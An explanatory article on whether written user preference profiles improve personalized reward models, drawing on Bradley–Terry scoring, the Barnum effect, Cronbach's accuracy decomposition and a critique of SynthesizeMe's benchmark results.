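# Personalized user profiles that merely restate generic preferences

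## What a written preference profile is and when it adds nothing

A written preference profile is a short text that describes what one person likes in an AI system's answers. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, usually writes it from a record of the person's past choices. A developer can then give the profile to a chatbot, so that its answers suit the person better, or to a second model that predicts which of two answers the person will prefer. One reader may want three sentences where another wants the full derivation, and a model trained on everyone's choices together has to settle on one kind of answer for both. A profile is supposed to add the information about the individual that such a model lacks, in a form that the person can read and correct.

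Many written preference profiles add nothing. A disappointing one might say that the user values accurate, clear and well-organised answers that address the question. This is true of nearly everyone, so a system that already aims at accuracy and clarity gains nothing from it. Catching the problem takes measurement, not just reading the profile, because a generic sentence can look like a careful observation about one person.

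### Pairwise choices and reward models

A written preference profile is based on pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. These choices are easy to collect, but each holds little information. The record shows which answer the person picked, but not whether they picked it for its length, its tone, a correct fact or an opinion they liked.

A reward model turns many choices into scores. It assigns a number $r(x,y)$ to each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, so that the answers people prefer score higher, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

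$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The predicted probability of a choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero gives each option 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

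A population model is one reward model fitted to everyone's choices and applied unchanged to each user. Suppose a share $q$ of users picks answer $y_1$ over $y_2$. The best-fitting gap between the two rewards is then $\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)$, which is 2.2 when 90% agree and zero when users split evenly. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an even split. One user prefers a formal answer and another prefers a casual one, so the pooled scores come out about equal and satisfy neither user. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), fitting a single Bradley–Terry model treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking.

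Still, the population model is a strong baseline. Where 90% of users agree, it predicts correctly for 90% of them without any information about individual users.

### From a few choices to a profile

A personal reward model's scores depend on the user, through a written profile, past examples or fitted numbers. Models that use written profiles often rely on a language model as a judge. The judge receives the prompt, two answers and any text about the user, and predicts which answer the user chose. Researchers measure its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons (ones not used to write the profile) in which it picks the same answer as the user. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

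Profile writers generally have little data about each user. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), for example, often infers a user's persona from 5 to 15 comparisons.

Most of the evidence comes from a few public collections of data. PRISM holds ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to chatbot answers (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). LaMP tests how well a model reproduces one person's own labels and texts, such as news categories and headlines (*Reasoning Meets Personalization*,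 2025).

PRISM also surveyed its participants before they saw any answers, which gives an idea of which preferences are generic. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the replies of 1,396 participants in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average importance was 89.6 for helpful answers, 88.7 for factual ones and 86.8 for well-written ones, with standard deviations of only 14 to 16 points. A profile that listed only those qualities would fit almost anyone in the sample. Participants differed much more on whether answers should reflect their own values (average 54.2, standard deviation 26.3), so a profile could capture differences between people on at least some subjects.

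### The shared part and the personal part

A simple piece of notation separates what a user has in common with others from what is the user's own:

$$r_u(x,y) = r_{\text{pop}}(x,y) + d_u(x,y).$$

Here $r_u$ is user $u$'s reward, $r_{\text{pop}}$ is the part that the population shares, and $d_u$ is the user's deviation from it. By convention, the deviations roughly cancel out across users. Otherwise, a taste that everybody shares could be counted in every $d_u$ and mistaken for a personal one.

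Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, build a reward model in exactly this form. A fixed language model converts each answer into a list of numbers $e(x,y)$. A matrix $V$ then picks out a few directions in those numbers along which answers can differ, and each user has a weight for every direction. The weights are the sum of a population term $\bar{w}$ and a user term $\delta_u$, so that

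$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar{w} + \delta_u).$$

Setting every user term $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a population model, and comparing it with the full model shows what the user terms contribute. The personal content of a written profile can't be removed this way because it is mixed with shared content, sometimes within a single sentence.

In this notation, a profile fails when it contains only the shared part. Adding it may change the judge's scores, but it shifts them in the same way for every user.

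Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a user's personal taste, $d_u$, changes a prediction only when it is large enough to reverse the gap in $r_{\text{pop}}$. If a user's taste favours one answer by 1 point but 90% of the population prefers the other, the gap falls from 2.2 to 1.2 and the prediction stays the same. If the population is evenly split, the same 1-point preference determines the prediction.

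A pair of answers is a consensus comparison if nearly all users choose the same answer, and a contested comparison if users divide. Even an excellent profile can help only a little on a dataset made up mostly of consensus comparisons.

### Three tests of a profile

Let $A(u,p)$ be the judge's pairwise accuracy on user $u$'s held-out comparisons when it receives profile $p$. Let $p_u$ be user $u$'s own profile, and let $A_{\text{pop}}(u)$ be the population model's accuracy on the same comparisons. Each quantity below is for one user, and researchers average it over users.

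The personal gain compares the user's own profile with the population model:

$$G(u) = A(u,p_u) - A_{\text{pop}}(u).$$

The wrong-user swap, also called a shuffled-profile ablation, keeps the judge and replaces the profile with that of another user $v$. The loss of accuracy is

$$S(u) = A(u,p_u) - A(u,p_v).$$

The contested gain is the personal gain computed on contested comparisons alone, marked here by the letter $C$:

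$$G_C(u) = A_C(u,p_u) - A_{\text{pop},C}(u).$$

Eldagla and colleagues make the same comparisons with fitted numbers instead of texts. They score a user's held-out pairs with a "global" direction fitted to everyone, a "personal" direction fitted to that user, and an "other-user" direction fitted to somebody chosen at random.

An invented example illustrates the tests. A user makes 100 new comparisons. On 80 of them, 90% of users agree, and on the other 20, users are evenly split. The population model gets 72 of the 80 right and, by chance, 10 of the 20, for a total of 82. A weak judge with no profile gets 75. Adding a generic profile about weighing accuracy and clarity raises its score to 80. A judge that matches the population model on the 80 consensus pairs and uses a specific profile gets 15 of the 20 contested pairs right, for a total of 87.

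| What makes the prediction | Consensus pairs right (of 80) | Contested pairs right (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, no profile | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| Weak judge, generic profile | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Population model | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Judge with the user's specific profile | 72 | 15 | 87 |
| Same judge with another user's specific profile | 72 | 10 | 82 |

The generic profile has a personal gain of minus 2 points and a contested gain of zero. Swapping it for another user's generic profile changes nothing, because the two texts are effectively the same. The specific profile gains 5 points overall and 25 on the contested pairs (75% against 50%). The overall gain is smaller because contested pairs make up a fifth of the comparisons and the profile gains nothing on the rest. Swapping in a stranger's specific profile returns the total to about 82, because a stranger's tastes match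 the user's half the time on evenly split pairs.

No single test is enough. Suppose the weak judge received the specific profile and used it well on the contested pairs, but remained weak on the others. It would score 65 and 15, for the same total of 80 as with the generic profile. Both profiles would have a personal gain of minus 2, although only the specific one contains information about the user. The swap distinguishes them because the generic profile's total stays at 80 while the specific profile's drops to 75.

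A swap can overstate the personal gain because the replacement profile can itself make the judge less accurate. If the replacement came from someone with opposite tastes, the judge in the table would get only 5 of the 20 contested pairs right, and the swap would show a loss of 10 points when the personal gain is 5. A user's history also includes the topics they ask about, so a swap can change the topic along with the taste. Researchers can reduce that problem with a matched swap, in which the replacement resembles the original in topic or content.

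Measuring the contested gain requires knowing which comparisons are contested, so several people have to judge the same pair. Most datasets don't include such repeated judgments. Zhang and colleagues report that each prompt in PRISM has a single annotator, while Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged.

### Why a gain over the same judge without a profile proves little

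The easiest experiment is to run a judge with and without the profile and report the difference. In the example, the generic profile passes this test by raising accuracy from 75 to 80. The specific profile's genuine gain over the population model is also five points, so a reader who sees only "five points better with profiles" cannot know which gain was measured.

The generic profile helps because it compensates for a weak judge. A judge may put too much weight on length or confident phrasing, and a reminder that the user likes accurate answers partly corrects this. The same reminder would have worked for any user, and using a better judge would also have worked.

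Beating chance doesn't show that a profile adds anything either. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test built from individual users' stated needs, reward models that receive no profile still pick the right answer 70 to 75% of the time, because personal criteria overlap with general qualities of a good answer, such as clear structure.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the personal information. Chen and colleagues predicted how PRISM participants would order the answers in conversations not used for fitting. Their pooled linear model, which used features such as length and formatting, ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding many kinds of personal information, including survey answers, demographics and weights fitted to the participant's other conversations, improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the linear model with a more flexible pooled model, still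 without personal information, improved it by 1.11 points. If they had compared a flexible personal model with the simple pooled one, most of the apparent benefit of personalization would have come from the flexibility. They recommend testing personal methods against a strong pooled baseline, which seems right.

An experiment with live conversations also supports this. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants about two years later to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary model. They had trained the second on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants, and the third on the same data plus a learned code for each participant. The fourth was given a description of the participant in its prompt, containing either demographic details alone or those details and a written summary of past preferences.

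On a 100-point scale, participants rated the individually tuned model 5.78 points above the ordinary one and the pooled model 4.33 points above it. About three quarters of the improvement therefore required no knowledge of the individual. The remaining 1.46 points were statistically significant, but participants' final rankings showed no clear difference between the individually tuned and pooled models.

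The chatbot with a description in its prompt scored 3.61 points lower than the ordinary model. Much of that gap came from its shorter answers, so the result is weak evidence against written profiles as such. The experiment also measured how much people liked a model's answers rather than how well it predicted their choices. But the experiment does show how large a "personalization gain" can look when a personalized model is compared only with a generic one.

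### How many comparisons a test needs

A gain of 5 correct answers in 100 may be luck. The usual check for two predictors on the same comparisons is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It ignores every comparison where both predictors are right or both are wrong, and counts the rest: wins, where only the profile was right, and losses, where only the population model was. If the profile added nothing, wins and losses would be equally likely, like heads and tails. With $b$ wins, $c$ losses, $n = b + c$ and more wins than losses, the exact two-sided p-value is

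$$p = 2\sum_{k=b}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^{n}}.$$

This is the probability of a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, from a fair coin.

In the example, the population model is wrong on 10 contested pairs and right on 10. A profile that is right 75% of the time should win about 7.5 of the pairs the model gets wrong and lose about 2.5 of the pairs it gets right. A typical result of eight wins and two losses gives a p-value of about 0.11, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold even though the profile works. With 400 comparisons in the same proportions, the gain would still be 5 points, but the 30 wins and 10 losses would give a p-value of about 0.002.

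Testing only the contested pairs raises the gain from 5 points to 25, but the wins and losses are still 8 and 2, so the problem remains. Restricting the test does help when the two predictors also disagree at random on consensus pairs, because it removes that noise.

Few individuals supply 400 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report a median of 19 per person in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Researchers therefore pool users, but choices by the same person are not independent, so McNemar's test on the pooled comparisons can give too small a p-value. One remedy is to resample whole people instead of single comparisons. Chen and colleagues did this and found a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.24 points around one of their two gains of 0.13. They did not correct for having tried a dozen sources of information.

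Scarce data limit the profile as well as the test. If a fifth of comparisons are contested, as in the example, a record of ten choices contains two contested ones on average, and a record of five contains none about a third of the time. The profile writer then has mostly consensus choices to explain, and these are most naturally explained by the winning answer being clearer or more accurate. Unless the user went against the majority, such a record gives no evidence of any other preference.

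That leaves open whether an empty profile belongs to a user with ordinary tastes or to one whose record is too short. The PRISM data suggest that the second is often the case. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much participants rewarded longer answers, with a spread between people of 0.17, compared with an average weight on length of 0.23. Yet when they split each person's conversations in half and estimated the person's weights on length and eleven other features separately from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.021. Simulated participants with real differences of the fitted size produced similarly low correlations. The participants did differ, but with a median of six conversations each, the estimates for individuals were mostly noise.

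Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but their relative priorities among qualities such as factuality and creativity did not predict that weight. Concrete written feedback like this was also the only personal information for which the interval around the gain in accuracy was entirely above zero.

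## Personality sketches that fit everyone

Psychologists encountered generic profiles decades earlier, in written descriptions of personality. Clinicians sometimes checked such a description by asking the client whether it was right. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, argued that the client's agreement is useless as evidence when the description would fit almost anyone. Nearly every trait exists in everyone to some degree, so people differ mainly in how strong each trait is. Telling a client that they sometimes doubt themselves therefore does little to distinguish them from other people.

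### Forer's classroom experiment

Bertram Forer worked at a Veterans Administration clinic in Los Angeles and taught an introductory psychology class. When he told the class about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a personality test built on hobbies, reading, job duties and secret hopes, the students asked to take it, and thirty-nine did. Forer promised each of them a short personality sketch once he had examined the papers. A week later he handed out typed sketches with their names on them.

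All 39 sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", and another described the reader as sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. He used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart, so nobody saw a neighbour's copy.

Before learning of the trick, the students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.26. They also marked each of the 13 statements true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 on average. All but one accepted the statement about self-criticism, while only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

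Sixteen students called the sketch perfect, but only two accepted every statement in it. All but one student rated the test itself 4 or 5, and these ratings had no significant relationship to how many statements the student had accepted. A few statements that fit seem to have been enough for students to approve of the test.

Forer gave nobody a genuine sketch, so his experiment couldn't show whether people like a generic description as much as a specific one. Later researchers made that comparison.

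### Which descriptions people accept

Psychologists now call the acceptance of generic descriptions the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed about three decades of replications, most of them with university students. Participants accepted favourable sketches more than unfavourable ones, though making a statement more or less flattering usually also changes how many people it fits. They tended to rate the same sketch as more accurate when told it was written specifically for them than when told it was "generally true of people", although two studies found no significant difference. Whether the sketch was a computer printout or handwritten made no reliable difference.

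The evidence is mixed on whether people notice that a sketch is generic. In several studies, students who were given a generic sketch as their own rated it as truer of themselves than of people in general. But when Harris and Greene (1984) asked students to rate the accuracy and individuality of their feedback separately, they rated a generic sketch as more accurate but less individual than genuine results from a personality inventory. Dickson and Kelly conclude that people can tell accuracy from uniqueness when asked directly, but that it is unclear whether they do so otherwise.

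They also object to calling the students gullible. They argue that people accept many of these statements because they fit and there is nothing to compare them with. That seems right, since most of the 38 students who admitted to self-criticism probably were self-critical, but they were wrong to think the test had revealed it.

### Cronbach's four components

Lee Cronbach, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, found a related problem in research on empathy. Researchers asked a judge to predict how another person had filled in a questionnaire, then used the prediction's accuracy to measure the judge's insight into that person. In *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a 1954 technical report that became a journal article in 1955, he showed algebraically that this score combines four components.

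Suppose a judge guesses the scores of $N$ people on $K$ traits. Let $a_{ij}$ be person $i$'s actual score on trait $j$, $g_{ij}$ the judge's guess and $\varepsilon_{ij} = g_{ij} - a_{ij}$ the error. Write $\bar\varepsilon$ for the average of all the errors, $\bar\varepsilon_{i\cdot}$ for the average error on person $i$ and $\bar\varepsilon_{\cdot j}$ for the average error on trait $j$. The mean squared error then splits exactly into four parts (Cronbach summed over traits where this version averages):

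$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\varepsilon_{ij}^2 =\;& \underbrace{\bar\varepsilon^{\,2}}_{\text{elevation}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(\bar\varepsilon_{i\cdot}-\bar\varepsilon)^2}_{\text{differential elevation}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j(\bar\varepsilon_{\cdot j}-\bar\varepsilon)^2}_{\text{stereotype accuracy}} \\
&+ \underbrace{\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}(\varepsilon_{ij}-\bar\varepsilon_{i\cdot}-\bar\varepsilon_{\cdot j}+\bar\varepsilon)^2}_{\text{differential accuracy}}
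\end{aligned}
$$

All four parts measure error, including the two named "accuracy", so smaller is better. Elevation is large when the judge's guesses are too high or too low on average. Differential elevation is large when the judge misjudges which people score high overall. Stereotype accuracy is large when the judge misjudges which traits run high in the group. Differential accuracy is the remaining error, which comes from misjudging who stands out on which trait.

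Borkenau and Leising (2016), in *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, use a small example to show how accurately a judge can describe people without knowing them. A hypothetical man, Tim, scores 5 for lazy, 7 for self-assured and 7 for friendly on scales from 0 to 9, where the average person scores 3, 6 and 8. Two more invented people, Ana and Ben, have scores chosen so that the three match that average. Judge A gives everyone the average scores. Judge B knows exactly how each person differs from the average, but wrongly believes that the average person scores 6 on every trait.

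| Person | Actual scores (lazy, self-assured, friendly) | Difference from average | Judge A's guess | Judge B's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim | 5, 7, 7 | +2, +1, −1 | 3, 6, 8 | 8, 7, 5 |
| Ana | 3, 5, 9 | 0, −1, +1 | 3, 6, 8 | 6, 5, 7 |
| Ben | 1, 6, 8 | −2, 0, 0 | 3, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 6 |

Judge A is never more than 2 points off. The correlation between Judge A's guesses and the actual scores is 0.92 for Tim, 0.95 for Ana and 0.99 for Ben, which would look like deep insight into all three. For Judge B, who has all the individual knowledge, the correlation for Tim is −0.76. Cronbach's components explain the reversal:

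| Part of the error | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0 | 0.1 |
| Differential elevation | 0.3 | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0 | 4.2 |
| Differential accuracy | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 1.3 | 4.3 |

### Agreement after removing the average

Psychologists later routinely subtracted the average profile before measuring agreement. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, distinguished a profile's normativeness, its resemblance to the average profile, from its distinctiveness. Subtracting the average score on each trait leaves the distinctive profile, which is the "difference from average" column above. This step can reverse a conclusion. Tim's and Ben's actual scores correlate at 0.96, suggesting that the two are very similar, but their distinctive profiles correlate at −0.76.

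Jeremy Biesanz's social accuracy model estimates both kinds of agreement at once. In simplified form, with $m_j$ for the average score on trait $j$, it is a regression:

$$g_{ij} = b_0 + b_N\, m_j + b_D\,(a_{ij} - m_j) + \text{error}.$$

The slope $b_N$ measures normative accuracy, or how closely the judge's ratings follow the average profile. The slope $b_D$ measures distinctive accuracy, or how far the ratings move when a person departs from the average. Judge A has $b_N = 1$ and $b_D = 0$, and Judge B has the reverse.

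Real judges of strangers are much closer to Judge A. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, analysed 2,851 pairings of students who had talked for two or three minutes and then rated each other on 24 items. Normative accuracy was 0.82 and distinctive accuracy was 0.09, measured against the students' self-ratings. When a student's self-rating was one point above average, a new acquaintance's rating rose by less than a tenth of a point. The distinctive accuracy was small but statistically reliable, and earlier first-impression studies found similar values, from 0.07 to 0.21.

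Different factors affect the two kinds of accuracy. Borkenau and Leising report that distinctive agreement rises as people get to know each other, and is higher for visible traits such as talkativeness than for private ones such as rumination. People describe those they like in favourable terms that resemble the average profile, so descriptions of well-liked people also resemble each other. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* (Biesanz and Human, 2010) reports an experiment in which telling people to form the most accurate impression they could raised distinctive accuracy and lowered normative accuracy, changes that an overall score could have hidden.

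### Knowing the average person is real knowledge

Normative accuracy reflects knowledge of what people are generally like, so it is not a mere artefact. Judge A had to know that people are generally more friendly than lazy, and Judge B went wrong by not knowing it. In *Knowing versus liking*, Rogers (2011) asked three groups of students to sort 24 descriptions by how well they fitted the average person. The students were accurate on the whole, and the most accurate also gave more normative ratings of the people they met or watched on video.

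The average profile is flattering, so these students may have been generous rather than drawing on knowledge of what is typical. Fradera (2016), in *What assumptions do we make about people when we first meet them?*, describes how Katherine Rogers and Jeremy Biesanz separated the two explanations in eight samples with over 2,000 students. They looked at traits that are equally undesirable but not equally common. For instance, being easily distracted seems about as bad as being disorganised but is more typical. They found that both knowledge of what is typical and a tendency to be favourable shape first impressions.

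Cronbach goes further and shows that ignoring individual differences is sometimes the best policy. Let $\sigma$ be the true spread (standard deviation) of a trait, $s$ the spread of a judge's guesses and $r$ the correlation between guesses and truth. If the judge has the average right, the mean squared error is

$$s^2 + \sigma^2 - 2rs\sigma,$$

which is lowest when $s = r\sigma$. Take IQ scores with a spread of 16 and a teacher whose guesses have a correlation of 0.4 with the truth. If the teacher's guesses also have a spread of 16, the error is about 307. Giving every pupil the average score would bring it down to 256. The best use of the teacher's information is to shrink the guesses to a spread of 6.4, for an error of 215. Cronbach's advice to teachers follows from this: depart from what suits the typical pupil only as far as the information about the individual is dependable.

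By the same reasoning, a bland preference profile may sometimes be justified when the record of a user's choices is short. A confident claim about unusual taste, based on only ten choices, could reverse predictions that the population model gets right. But this defence is limited, because a system with a population model already has the information about the average user that a person meeting a stranger would have to supply.

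### Two lessons for written preference profiles

A user's approval of a profile does not show that the profile is specific to them. Forer made this argument about personality tests. Applying it to preference profiles is an inference, since none of these experiments used texts based on people's choices between answers. But the conditions are similar, because a generic preference profile is also mildly flattering and labelled as personal.

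Research on related uses of AI has similar findings. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a thesis, reports that people found fictitious AI predictions about themselves more valid and more personalized when the predictions were positive. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) uses the Barnum effect to explain much of the "scary" accuracy that Chinese social media users report in fortune-telling by the chatbot DeepSeek. This explanation is an interpretation of posts, and people are more likely to post when a prediction seems strikingly accurate.

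Users could still provide useful evidence if developers gave them the harder task of finding their own profile among those of other users. Greene and colleagues (1979), whose work Dickson and Kelly review, ran a similar test by giving students their real inventory profile and an inverted one. Senior and graduate students could reliably pick out their own, while second-year students managed it in one experiment and failed in another. Developers would be wise to run the test before showing users their profile alone, because a description can change how people see themselves. In another study in the review, students who read an astrological profile describing them as dominant later rated themselves as more dominant.

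The other lesson is to remove the average before measuring agreement. Cronbach recommended this for studies of sensitivity to individuals, and applying it to preference profiles is again an inference. Here the population model takes the place of the average person. A choice between two answers has no trait score to subtract from, so the nearest equivalents are the personal gain and the contested gain. Comparisons between the profiles themselves also need to account for the average, since many randomly paired personas in SynthesizeMe pass as a match.

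Researchers also have to decide which group's average to subtract. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a study of couples, subtracted separate averages for men and women so that a trait typical of one sex would not count as distinctive. For preference profiles, the relevant group might be a country or a profession. A profile that restates what most users in one country want could beat a worldwide population model and still reveal nothing about the individual.

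## Personas written from a few choices in SynthesizeMe

SynthesizeMe turns a few of a person's choices into a written profile, called a persona. Ryan and colleagues presented it in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, together with PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark for personal reward models. They published their full instructions to the models and many sample personas, so readers can trace how a profile is derived from a user's choices and how it affects predictions. SynthesizeMe helps a language model predict what users will choose, but with the largest model tested, the help came from examples of the user's past choices, and the persona added nothing measurable.

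### From choices to a persona

Ryan and colleagues designed SynthesizeMe for short records of a user's choices that don't include the reasons for them. A language model guesses the reasons, and the method keeps the guesses that lead to correct predictions.

They put each user's conversations in order of time. The earliest 50% of the record supplies material for the persona, the next 20% serves for checking it (the validation choices), and the last 30% is the final test. The method then has three steps:

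1. A language model reads a prompt and the two answers, speculates about the user, and predicts which answer the user picked. It has no information about the user at this stage, and its instructions say that it may be wrong. If the prediction is correct, the program keeps the choice and the reasoning. Otherwise it discards both. The program does this ten times with random subsets of the user's choices, and keeps the set that best helps a judge predict the validation choices.
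2. The language model reads the winning set and writes the persona.
3. The program repeats the first step, but this time the model can read the persona while it predicts. The best of ten sets becomes a list of example comparisons.

The judge receives the persona and the examples along with each new pair of answers.

A program called MIPROv2 searched automatically for the instruction for writing personas. It generated 20 candidate instructions and 20 sets of sample personas, then used 30 trials to look for the combination whose personas most improved a judge's predictions for PRISM users outside the test group. Some of the winning instructions are strange. The one for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, is to imagine being a detective investigating eerie and surreal events. The one for the 70-billion-parameter model is to write a persona that reflects the user's liking for modern approaches,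 interest in art and social justice, and struggles with pessimism. These traits presumably come from a few people in the training data and would be wrong for most others.

### How the benchmark selects comparisons

PersonalRewardBench takes its comparisons from Chatbot Arena and PRISM and passes them through three filters.

| Comparisons remaining (users) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
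| After keeping users with at least five comparisons | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| After keeping questions where tastes could differ | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| After dropping pairs on which five AI judges agree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The middle filter uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove requests where two reasonable people couldn't disagree about which answer is better, such as sorting a list of numbers. The model's classifications matched Ryan and colleagues' own labels 83% of the time.

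For the last filter, five language models judge every remaining pair, and the program drops the pairs on which all five agree. It drops them because one answer is often nonsense, and a user who chose it may have made a mistake or been trying to trick the system.

However, this filter selects pairs that divide AI judges, which may not be the pairs that divide users. Five judges could split over which of two technical explanations is correct, even though nearly every user who knows the subject would choose the same one. They could also all prefer a long, neatly formatted answer that half of users dislike, and the filter would then discard a pair that divides users.

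The population model's accuracy gives a rough idea of how many contested pairs remain. On evenly split pairs, a model without information about the user gets 50% right on average, unless the prompt's wording reveals the user's taste. The 70B population model gets 71.48% of the Chatbot Arena pairs right. If a share $s$ of the pairs were evenly split and the model were perfect on all the others, its accuracy would be $1 - s/2$, so $s$ can be at most about 57%. The same calculation gives a limit of 73% for PRISM. The true shares are probably lower because no model is perfect on the rest. So users lean the same way on a good part of the benchmark.

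### Accuracy with and without the persona

The results for Llama 3.3 70B, in percent with 95% confidence intervals, separate the persona from the examples:

| What makes the prediction | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 56.69 ± 4.05 | 54.35 ± 1.24 |
| Judge with persona | 53.70 ± 4.05 | 53.84 ± 1.25 |
| Judge with examples | 61.97 ± 3.96 | 57.76 ± 1.25 |
| Judge with persona and examples | 61.97 ± 3.96 | 56.99 ± 1.25 |
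| Population model | 71.48 ± 5.11 | 63.50 ± 1.73 |
| Population model with personas | 72.18 ± 5.28 | 64.03 ± 1.70 |
| Population model with personas and examples | 72.18 ± 5.28 | 63.44 ± 1.70 |

The judge did slightly worse with the persona than without it on both datasets, but the differences are well within the margin of error, so the persona appears to have had no effect. Examples raised accuracy by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. Adding the persona to the examples did not change accuracy on Chatbot Arena and lowered it by 0.8 points on PRISM.

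SynthesizeMe's best-known result is a gain of 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena. This matches the gap between its score of 61.97% and the 57.57% scored by a judge that received running notes about the user, in imitation of ChatGPT's memory feature. A judge given only the examples also scored 61.97%, so the gain doesn't depend on the persona. Ryan and colleagues call the examples crucial and suggest that they convey nuances the personas miss.

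The persona helped a smaller judge more. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote personas with the 70B model's instruction, its accuracy rose from 53.70% to 59.15% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.80% to 54.95% on PRISM. With examples, it reached 61.62% and 55.24%. A persona can therefore improve a judge's predictions, but this judge started only a few points above chance, so the gain could also come from generic advice. Giving the judge another user's persona would have shown whether it did, but SynthesizeMe does not report that test.

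The population model beat the best 70B judge by 9.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 5.7 on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered data, including the test users' earlier choices but with nothing to identify who made them. The closest they came to measuring a personal gain was adding personas to this model, which raised its accuracy by 0.70 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.53 on PRISM. The reward models' Chatbot Arena scores are all multiples of 1/284, which suggests that the test had 284 comparisons. If so, the personas raised correct predictions from 203 to 205. Averaged over three model sizes and both datasets, however, they lowered the population model's accuracy by 0.2 points.

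The personas may have helped less than they could have because the reward model had limited training in using them. Many Chatbot Arena users had made too few choices to create a persona from, so only 18% of the training comparisons came with one, compared with 59% for PRISM.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba reran SynthesizeMe on the same benchmark in *P-GenRM*, using Llama 3.1 70B and averaging five runs. The full method raised the judge's accuracy from 57.02% to 63.14% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.02% to 58.19% on PRISM. It raised the population model's accuracy only from 71.12% to 72.05% on Chatbot Arena and from 63.44% to 63.74% on PRISM, and both gains are smaller than the standard errors of the scores. Higher scores were possible, since the team's own personal reward model reached 73.42% and 66.21%.

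Consistent with these numbers, Ryan and colleagues advise developers who have thousands of choices from similar users to train a population model before adding any personalization. They recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for judges that work from a prompt, including commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

### Gains with other models and longer records

The broadest evidence for SynthesizeMe comes from seven more judges across three model families. The full method raised accuracy in 12 of 14 tests.

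| Judge | Chatbot Arena, plain judge (%) | Change with SynthesizeMe (points) | PRISM, plain judge (%) | Change with SynthesizeMe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.4 | +0.4 | 55.1 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.7 | +3.2 | 56.3 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.2 | +2.5 | 56.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.9 | +1.9 | 56.1 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.2 | +1.4 | 57.0 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3 | −0.5 | 56.7 | +1.7 |
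| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1 | −1.8 | 56.5 | +1.3 |

The average gain was 1.0 point on Chatbot Arena and 1.3 points on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues could afford repeated runs only for the three Qwen models, from Alibaba. Three of the six gains for those models were statistically significant. The GPT and Gemini scores come from single runs.

Both losses were on Chatbot Arena, with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned these models on the public Chatbot Arena data. If so, the models had already learned what the site's visitors tend to like. Alternatively, a stronger judge may make fewer of the mistakes that general advice can correct. Under either explanation, SynthesizeMe gives a weaker judge some information about users in general.

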